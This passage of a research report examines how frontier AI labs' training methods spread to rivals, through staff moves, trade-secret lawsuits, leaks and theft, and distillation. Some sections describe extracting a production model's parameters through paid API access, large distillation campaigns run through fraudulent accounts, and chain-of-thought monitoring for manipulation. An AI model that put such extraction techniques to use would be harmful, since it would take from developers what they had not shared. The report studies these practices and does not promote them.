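Citation lags fit the view that ideas spread faster in fields where people publish them promptly, though this evidence is indirect. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the typical lag before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations appear long after people learn of an idea, so the ratio of the two lags is more informative than their length.

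### How often AI researchers move

Two firms have counted moves between AI labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

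| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Retention of staff hired in the past two years (SignalFire) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% | 27% |

At these growth rates, at least 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and about half of OpenAI's, would have joined within the past year. Many came from universities or from companies that do not train frontier models. Even so, labs growing this fast gain far more knowledge from new hires than they lose when employees leave.

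The more people know a secret, the sooner a departure is likely to expose it. Suppose 50 employees know a method, 10% of them leave each year, and 60% of leavers join one of three main rivals, as at DeepMind. On average, three people who know the method then join a rival each year, the first after four months. If only five employees know it, the average wait is 40 months. This is the reasoning behind compartmentalization. In this calculation, a secret is exposed as soon as someone who knows it joins a rival, even if that person tells no one or the rival can't use it.

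In a 2023 memo, Luke Sernau argued that secrecy was moot because researchers kept leaving Google. DeepMind was then hiring about twelve people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring two. Slower hiring can also lower this ratio, so it doesn't show how much departures have increased. But departures have continued, which was the condition Sernau attached to his argument.

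Secrecy may have caused some of the departures. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's position in the job market worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less appealing to people who want to do research. Current and former employees gave other reasons, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, a shift from open-ended research to products, and shares in competitors that had not yet gone public, so the timing doesn't show how many people left over publishing. If many did, rules meant to keep DeepMind's research from rivals also led some of its researchers to join them.

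### Founders and star recruits

Former staff can also take what they know into a company of their own. Former OpenAI employees, including several who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. DeepMind staff have founded several companies. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to found Reflection AI, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. A new company that raises as much as Ineffable Intelligence did can soon buy the chips it needs to use what its founders know.

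Some start-up founders return to a large lab. Lilian Weng co-founded Thinking Machines, then left and was reported days later to be rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Three other co-founders had left within the previous year. One of them, Barret Zoph, went back to OpenAI in January 2026 and then to Google DeepMind in August, according to Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026), an automated survey of press reports.

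Google lost two of its best-known researchers in June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Shazeer had co-led Gemini, so he presumably knew far more about Google's current methods than an ordinary engineer. DeepMind had already published AlphaFold 2's method, so Jumper's colleagues could take little secret knowledge of it with them.

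Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the closest thing to an experiment. Meta paid about $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several of his colleagues as part of the deal (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). It then recruited heavily from other labs. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI in June and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group a month later. Keenable's *The AI talent war* (2026), another automated count, lists 46 publicly reported moves between frontier labs since the start of 2025, 19 of them to Meta. The true number is certainly higher, because most moves never make the news.

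Meta first scored above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, about ten months after Zhao left OpenAI. It took that long even though Meta had plenty of chips and had hired people who had recently worked on its competitors' models. This counts against the idea that a secret is lost as soon as someone who knows it changes jobs. The recruits may still have helped a lot, since Meta might have taken much longer without them. Building a new team and training a new series of models takes months in any case, and the recruits may have kept their former employers' secrets.

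### What a mover may lawfully take

An employee who changes jobs keeps their general skill and experience, such as three years' practice at keeping large training runs stable. Code, datasets and internal documents belong to the employer, and taking them can be a crime as well as grounds for a civil suit. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, also lists model architectures, optimisation methods and deployment strategies as possible trade secrets, and an engineer can remember all three without copying any files.

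Knowledge of which approaches failed can be a trade secret too, but a former employer can hardly detect that a researcher is avoiding an experiment that failed. This knowledge can save a lot of work. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average. If a new recruit can rule out five that fail, the average drops to three, even though the recruit hasn't revealed anything about the one that works.

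California gives employers few ways to prevent this. Its courts do not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a rival for a set period. They also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", under which courts in some other states can act against a former employee whose new job is so similar to the old one that they could not avoid using the old employer's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that a California court held in 2002 that this doctrine would in effect turn ordinary employment agreements into non-competes, and that another held in 2010 that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation.

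British law is stricter on employees, which matters because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Courts there can enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope. Employers can also put departing employees on garden leave, paying them through a notice period while keeping them away from the work. Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes and very high pay among the ways AI companies were trying to keep their best researchers.

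The illustrative waiting-time model shows how much such a delay could achieve. Without publication, a secret in that model lasted 3.0 months on average. If everyone who moves must first spend six months at home, the staff route delivers nothing during those six months, while the other routes carry on at a combined rate of 6/24 a month. The expected wait becomes:

(1 − e^(−6 × 6/24)) × 24/6 + e^(−6 × 6/24) × 3.0 ≈ 3.8 months

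Permanently banning staff from moving to rivals would raise it only to 4.0 months. Six months of garden leave achieves most of that gain because a rival has usually got the secret some other way by the time the leave ends. A lab gets this benefit only if everyone who knows the method works under such a contract, because even one colleague in California can still leave and start at a rival at once.

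### Suits between AI companies

Where employers can't stop people from leaving, they can sue over any trade secrets those people take. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports lawyers' view that AI companies are increasingly doing so, partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI poorly.

The most relevant case is xAI's suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025 after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at about the same time. xAI accused two of them of taking source code. It is separately suing one of the two, senior engineer Xuechen Li, who denies wrongdoing. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI but let xAI amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

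xAI's second attempt concerned a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that otherwise any such question could expose them to liability. xAI has appealed. In its opening brief of 24 August, summarised in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), it argues that the ruling sets "an impossibly high bar" for such claims.

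xAI's earlier court win against Li had weakened its position. The court had barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. As Beck Reed Riden points out, this left xAI with no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything Li knew.

If the suit had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that a particular file or method influenced OpenAI's models. Companies in other fields have managed this with indirect evidence. In 2019 the self-driving company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another key employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual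 place as WeRide. In frontier AI, rapid progress is weaker evidence of copying, because every lab releases better models every few months. When a lab also withholds its training methods, it is harder to tell whether it copied a competitor's technique.

Apple's suit against OpenAI is larger but concerns consumer devices. Apple sued in July 2026, naming two former employees, and in August it said at least 11 more had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of learning about an unreleased device by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it. Apple denies the counterclaims and says OpenAI is under orders to stop using Apple's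 confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

A company that partly wins its suit may still not slow its competitor. In February 2026 a judge found that three former Palantir employees had probably broken confidentiality and non-solicitation agreements when they founded the AI start-up Percepta, but let them keep working there (Bloomberg Law, *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup*, 2026). So far, none of these suits has established that one frontier lab used another's training method.

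### When the secret is out of date

A secret can also lose its value before a former employee can use it, as in the Texas case CreateAI v. Bot Auto, decided on 15 September 2026. CreateAI was a pioneer of self-driving trucks before it closed its American trucking business and turned to AI entertainment. Its former chief executive founded Bot Auto, which continued to develop self-driving trucks, and CreateAI accused the new company of using its secrets.

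Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, explains why CreateAI's claim against Bot Auto met difficulty in court. CreateAI used several convolutional neural networks, an older type of network common in image recognition. To train them, workers had to label objects and hazards in images from thousands of miles of driving, and CreateAI regarded its expensive labelling system as a trade secret. Bot Auto used a single transformer that learned mostly from unlabelled data, and the appeals court accepted evidence that the old labelling rules were of little use for this approach. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but the court held that this did not show Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed labelling system.

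The ruling does not mean that an obsolete secret loses legal protection. The court was reviewing only a trial judge's refusal to grant a temporary injunction, on preliminary evidence, and it had other grounds for its decision. For example, CreateAI had shown investors the layout of its trucks' sensors, so the layout was hardly secret. The case is relevant to algorithmic leads because it illustrates how a researcher's knowledge loses value with time. A change of architecture can make years of that knowledge useless, though a general understanding of how to run experiments remains useful.

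### Talk between labs

Employees also pass on information without changing jobs. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains why engineers have good reason to consult their counterparts at competing firms. Much specialised know-how is never published, and working it out alone is slow and expensive. The people most likely to have it already are those making a similar product elsewhere.

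AI researchers talk in much the same way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes that some researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be important proprietary secrets. His friends at one company often pass on good gossip about another. He also says some labs are good at tracking rumours about competitors. His contacts in AI safety are more careful and usually share only what their employers would approve of.

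In May 2026 Buck tried to estimate how far ahead of outsiders insiders are in what they know. He asked how many months early an outsider would have to learn everything they learn, including rumours, for this to be as useful as a job at a frontier lab with the usual access to private information. His median guess was 2.5 months, and AI company staff he asked gave similar answers.

The estimate is a personal judgement about information that helps make AI safe, not a measure of an algorithmic lead. Buck considers unpublished details of safety training the most valuable inside information and advances in algorithms the least, so a technique that halved the cost of training could be worth billions to a competitor but hardly affect the estimate. The outsider in the comparison is also unusually well connected and already hears some of the leaks. For someone who relies on published papers, n would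 be larger.

A rival lab might learn more or less from gossip than Buck does. Its engineers can see why a half-heard remark matters and test it the same week, but people at other labs have more reason to be careful around them. Buck thinks the gossip may stop if AI systems begin to greatly speed up AI research.

### Has anyone traced a method to a move?

No published study appears to have shown that a particular researcher's move spread a particular method. Such a study would need to establish when the first lab found the method, who knew it, when one of them left, and when the new employer began to use it. Most of this information is available only to the labs. Anthropic's founding doesn't clearly show that a move spread a method. Its founders had inside knowledge of GPT-3, but OpenAI had already published GPT-3's method, so other companies could have learned much of it by reading.

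Researchers could instead compare many moves to see whether labs that hire from the lab that invented a method adopt it sooner than labs that don't. They would need to know which methods each lab uses, but the labs stopped disclosing that around the time the hiring campaigns began. They would also need to account for why labs hire. A company that recruits a reinforcement learning specialist has usually already decided to invest in reinforcement learning, and might have worked out the method a few months later without the recruit.

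## How much gets out through leaks, theft and espionage?

Since 2022, several cases have become public in which confidential material left a frontier lab or one of its suppliers without permission. Nobody has publicly traced a rival's frontier model to any of them. This is only weak evidence that theft matters little, because a successful thief keeps quiet and the victim may never notice.

| Case | What got out | Algorithmic insight? | Known beneficiary | State of the evidence |
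|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Files on chips and training systems | In part | The thief and his start-up | Theft proved in court |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | Probably | One hacker | Two anonymous sources |
| GPT-4, July 2023 | Size, architecture, amount of data | In part | Anyone who read it | Press report that OpenAI has not confirmed |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Instructions for clients' data projects | In part | None | Journalists saw the files |
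| Anthropic, March 2026 | Code of a coding agent | Yes, but not for training | Anyone who copied it | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Mercor, spring 2026 | Unclear | Possibly | Hackers | Company confirmed the breach |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | None | Criminal charge, not yet tried |

### Two losses at OpenAI in 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article, attributes this account to two unnamed people. A forum like that probably contains ideas short enough to state in a message, but neither source described what the hacker read.

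OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later fired him but denies that it did so because he raised these concerns. No public evidence connects the stolen details to a competitor.

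The second loss was GPT-4's design. On 10 July 2023, just under four months after the model's release, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave SemiAnalysis' paying subscribers much of what OpenAI had withheld. The details soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder (2023). According to these details, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. It reportedly has 16 "expert" networks of about 111 billion parameters each and sends each token through only two of them.

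With those numbers, outsiders could do for GPT-4 the calculation that OpenAI had made possible for GPT-3 and then prevented:

6 × (2 × 111 billion) × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 55 times GPT-3's training compute, and slightly too low because it leaves out the parameters that every token uses.

The leaked figures are plausible but unconfirmed. They are consistent with each other, since 16 times 111 billion is close to 1.8 trillion, and they mostly agree with earlier claims by the programmer George Hotz and others, though those claims may have had the same source. In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE", which many people took to be GPT-4 (Windows Report, *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*, 2024). Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and might well know the true size, but it could also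 have used the rumoured number.

Only part of this was algorithmic insight. Google researchers had published the mixture-of-experts technique for language models in 2017, so rivals learned mainly that OpenAI had used it in its best model, and with which settings. That could have saved them some failed experiments, but it does not seem to have been essential. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, does not use the technique and instead uses all its parameters for every token. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI kept the design secret because others could replicate it, and they expected at least eight companies, including Google and Baidu, to catch up soon.

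### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload.

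The files covered hardware blueprints and the software platforms on which Google trains large language models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight leaves out computing power, so it excludes chip blueprints but includes software that gets more training out of the same chips. Nothing reported from the trial suggests that Ding took the recipe for a particular model.

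In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The second offence requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets to benefit the People's Republic of China. But in June Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), and left the question of the Chinese government for later.

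On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He said nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, but upheld the convictions for it. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his convictions, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes.

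Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. Although the theft is proved, there is no public evidence that Zhisuan ever built the supercomputer or trained a competitive model, so any effect on rivals' progress remains unproved.

### Accidents and suppliers

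Organisations also disclose information by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 11% of reported American data breaches were unintentional disclosures by the organisation itself. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a software package it published. The code ran to about half a million lines, and Anthropic attributed the mistake to human error.

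The code controls what instructions the model gets, which tools it can call and how the agent keeps track of a long task. RAND's definition includes such scaffolding, so this was a loss of algorithmic insight. The code did not include the weights of any Claude model or the method of training one. Programmers posted copies and a rewritten version within days. This is the only case in the table where people openly built something from what got out. A competing lab could have studied the code just as easily, but most labs already had their own coding agents.

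Suppliers of training data are another weak point, because they often work for several labs at once and know what each is asking for. Instructions to the people who write and grade examples can show which skills a lab is trying to teach and how it judges a good answer. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left dozens of documents about its work for Meta, Google and xAI, some marked confidential, open to anyone with the link. In spring 2026 Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data, confirmed that hackers had breached it through a widely used open-source tool. Wired reported that Meta suspended its work with the company. There is no public evidence that one lab obtained another's methods in either case.

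### Two cases from October 2026

The FBI announced on 13 October 2026 that it had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a San Francisco conference room used by executives (Leavy, 2026, *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*). n-tv's *OpenAI-Mitarbeiter wird wegen verstecktem Abhörgerät festgenommen* (2026) reports that the 35-year-old suspect's attempt was discovered. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as saying that prosecutors have not charged the engineer, a Saudi national, with foreign espionage. The government has also not said whether he was acting alone.

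These are allegations, and it is not public whether the device recorded anything. Executives also discuss spending, products and lawsuits, so even a working bug might have picked up little about how OpenAI trains its models.

Also in October, the security company Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that had posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the group wanted the logins of AI policy experts. These experts may know a good deal about coming regulations but are unlikely to have a lab's training code.

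### What RAND's experts thought possible

The known cases involved a messaging system, an employee's cloud account, a software package, shared documents and a meeting room. RAND's catalogue of ways to take an insight is broader, with 44 attack vectors in nine categories, from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights and added six for insights. Five of the six concern former employees, staff coaxed into revealing insights in conversation, and outsiders or insiders who watch or listen.

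RAND consulted 20 experts around a two-day workshop in May 2025 to judge which methods are realistic. They considered five classes of attacker. The weakest was one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and the strongest was a leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The experts rated human sources and careless talk as highly feasible for every class. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

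These ratings measure how feasible the experts judged each attack to be, not how often theft occurs. RAND asked them for yes-or-no answers and converted the totals to a five-point scale, so a high score means that most of them thought an attack could work, even if nobody has attempted it. The panel also leaned heavily towards security professionals, with only one member listed as an expert in AI research. Security specialists are well placed to judge whether an attacker could obtain a document, but less so whether the document would help another lab. RAND did not try to measure the damage from any theft.

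### Why the known cases settle so little

A lab may never notice that a spy has copied a file, because the original stays in place, unlike a stolen chip. A lab that does notice has reasons to stay silent. OpenAI's staff knew of the 2023 intrusion about 15 months before the public did. By the time the public found out, OpenAI had lost its GPT-4 lead to other closed labs, so the news came too late to help outsiders understand the race as it happened.

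The recipient has even more reason to hide the theft. Withheld methods and frequent releases make copying easy to hide as well as hard to prove in court. The thieves who get caught are probably less skilled than those who don't. If Chhabria's description of Ding is right, we can learn little from Ding's case about what a capable intelligence service could do.

How much can be inferred from the lack of a traced case depends on how often thefts become public, which nobody knows. If each theft that helps a rival had a 5% chance of becoming public, a single theft would have a 95% chance of staying hidden, and twenty would have a 36% chance of all staying hidden (0.95²⁰). The lack of a known case would then favour one theft over twenty by less than three to one. If half of all thefts became public, the chance of all twenty staying hidden would be about one in a million, so the lack of a known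 case would almost rule out twenty thefts.

In the illustrative waiting-time model, a secret would take 24 months on average to get out if leaks and theft were the only route. At that rate, stopping them completely would lengthen the wait for an unpublished secret from 3.0 months to 3.4. If the true figure were six months instead of 24, the wait would be 2.2 months, and stopping leaks and theft would add more than a month. The published cases are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

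### Claims of state-backed theft

American officials have described Chinese theft of AI technology in much stronger terms than the published evidence supports. Ding's prosecution gave them a chance to prove a link to the Chinese state in court. Prosecutors showed that he had pointed investors to China's national AI policies and had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. They also said that company documents discussed replicating and upgrading Google's platform for China's needs (Business Today, 2026). Chhabria did not think this evidence was enough to show that Ding knew or intended that the government would benefit.

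Two months after that ruling, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The underlying theft did take place, but the accusation is against a company and doesn't supply the link between Zhisuan and the Chinese state that the judge found missing. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements came from long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. It published no more evidence for this denial than the State Department had for its accusation.

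In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematically extracting the capabilities of American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). The agencies meant distillation, which doesn't require stolen documents. Counting distillation as espionage overstates the evidence that algorithms are being stolen.

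The agencies may have classified evidence that they would struggle to publish in full without revealing how they got it. The public record supports only the narrower claim that individuals have taken confidential AI material and that at least one of them meant to use it for a Chinese company. It contains no case of a state stealing a training method that was then used to build a known model.

### From a stolen file to a working model

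A state or large company also gains far more from the same stolen method than Ding's start-up could have. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $63 million. If a stolen method made training three times as efficient, a large company planning a run of that size could save $42 million, or spend the full amount and get three times the effective compute. A start-up with $1 million could do training that would otherwise cost $3 million, which is still only one twenty-first of GPT-4's training cost.

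Using stolen secrets takes expertise and time as well as money. The 2,000 pages that Ding took describe systems built around Google's own chips, and a company using other hardware would have to adapt or rewrite much of the software. A short idea is easier to reuse, but someone still has to pick it out of a stolen chat log and test it. Even a well-equipped lab then needs time for a new training run, while the victim keeps improving its own models.

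## How much can rivals learn from the product itself?

Once a lab sells a model, rivals can learn from it without spying on the lab or hiring its staff. They know that the result is possible, can look for clues to the model's design in its behavior, speed and price, and can train their own models on its answers. None of this gives them the lab's training method, but training on the answers can reduce their need for it.

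### What a release proves

Learning that something works changes which projects are worth funding. Suppose an experiment would cost $50 million and bring in $300 million if it succeeded. A lab that thinks the experiment has a 10% chance of success expects $30 million back, so it won't run it. If a competitor's product raises that estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $180 million, and the lab will probably start at once.

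OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Its charts showed o1 improving with more training and thinking time, which gave rivals reason to expect that further spending would pay off. OpenAI also printed examples of the model's reasoning on several hard problems. It did not disclose what it had rewarded during training, which problems it had used or how much compute the training took.

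A follower that knows which approaches are promising should run fewer failed experiments, and could use more of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The comparison is inconclusive because MiniMax fit the pattern and Z.ai did not.

### Clues in behaviour, speed and price

Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. This pattern fits a model trained largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. But many methods would produce the same pattern, and outsiders guessed wrong about some of them. A popular theory was that OpenAI used a second model to grade each reasoning step, or searched through many possible lines of thought. DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 R1 paper that it had tried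 both without success, and that rewarding correct final answers had worked.

Speed puts a rough limit on a model's size. To produce a token, the chips must read from memory every parameter that the token uses. Suppose a service runs on eight chips that can together read 26 trillion bytes a second, each parameter takes up one byte, and a customer receives 100 tokens a second. Then:

26 trillion / 100 = 260 billion parameters per token, at most

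The limit doesn't hold if the lab uses more chips than the customer assumes, or a technique that produces several tokens per reading. Price is an even less precise guide because outsiders don't know the lab's profit margin.

Researchers have also recovered exact numbers through public interfaces. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary paid access to find the internal width and one complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. Knowing a model's width would help a rival little, and OpenAI had published such widths in the GPT-3 paper. No published study appears to have recovered a training method this way.

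### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

OpenAI decided to show customers only a model-generated summary of o1's chain of thought, not the raw text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for problems such as manipulation. Monitoring works only if the model writes its thoughts freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its policies. It also did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training.

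In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning. As a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy about the decision to hide it. According to Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google at first let Gemini users see the raw reasoning but later hid it, probably because it feared distillation.

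### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to a stronger "teacher" model. It saves the replies, including the reasoning if it can get it, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own "student" model to predict the saved text one token at a time. For a prompt x and a reply made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces this sum:

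−Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Over millions of replies, the student learns to write much like the teacher.

The original distillation technique, from 2015, trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Rivals can't do that with a closed model, because its interface doesn't give them enough of those probabilities. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists other ways to use a teacher, including cleaning training data and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

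A developer with a million solutions from a rival's model can train its own model to solve similar problems, but it still won't know how the rival chose its training problems, what it rewarded or how it kept training stable. When the rival applies the same method to a new subject, the developer must wait for the rival's next model and copy again. The developer's models can therefore score nearly as well as the rival's while its methods remain behind. Epoch AI argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, and that a lab with less compute can overtake the leaders only by improving its own algorithms and data faster than they do.

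A student model can still outperform its teacher. Lambert cites the period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. The White House wrote in an April 2026 memo that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

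Distillation also replaces some of a lab's own compute, because the rival's chips generate the training data. Lambert thinks Chinese labs rely on distillation because they can't get enough chips of their own. Their results, which are surprisingly good for their hardware, may therefore come partly from their rivals' compute rather than from equally good algorithms.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

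OpenAI privately raised concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs and was using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

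In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
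|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

These are Anthropic's own counts of its competitors' behaviour, and nobody outside the company has verified them. They also mix different uses. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. It found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, so the total is larger than the amount of training data. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and advance research on model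 architecture. If so, Alibaba used the product to improve its methods as well as its model.

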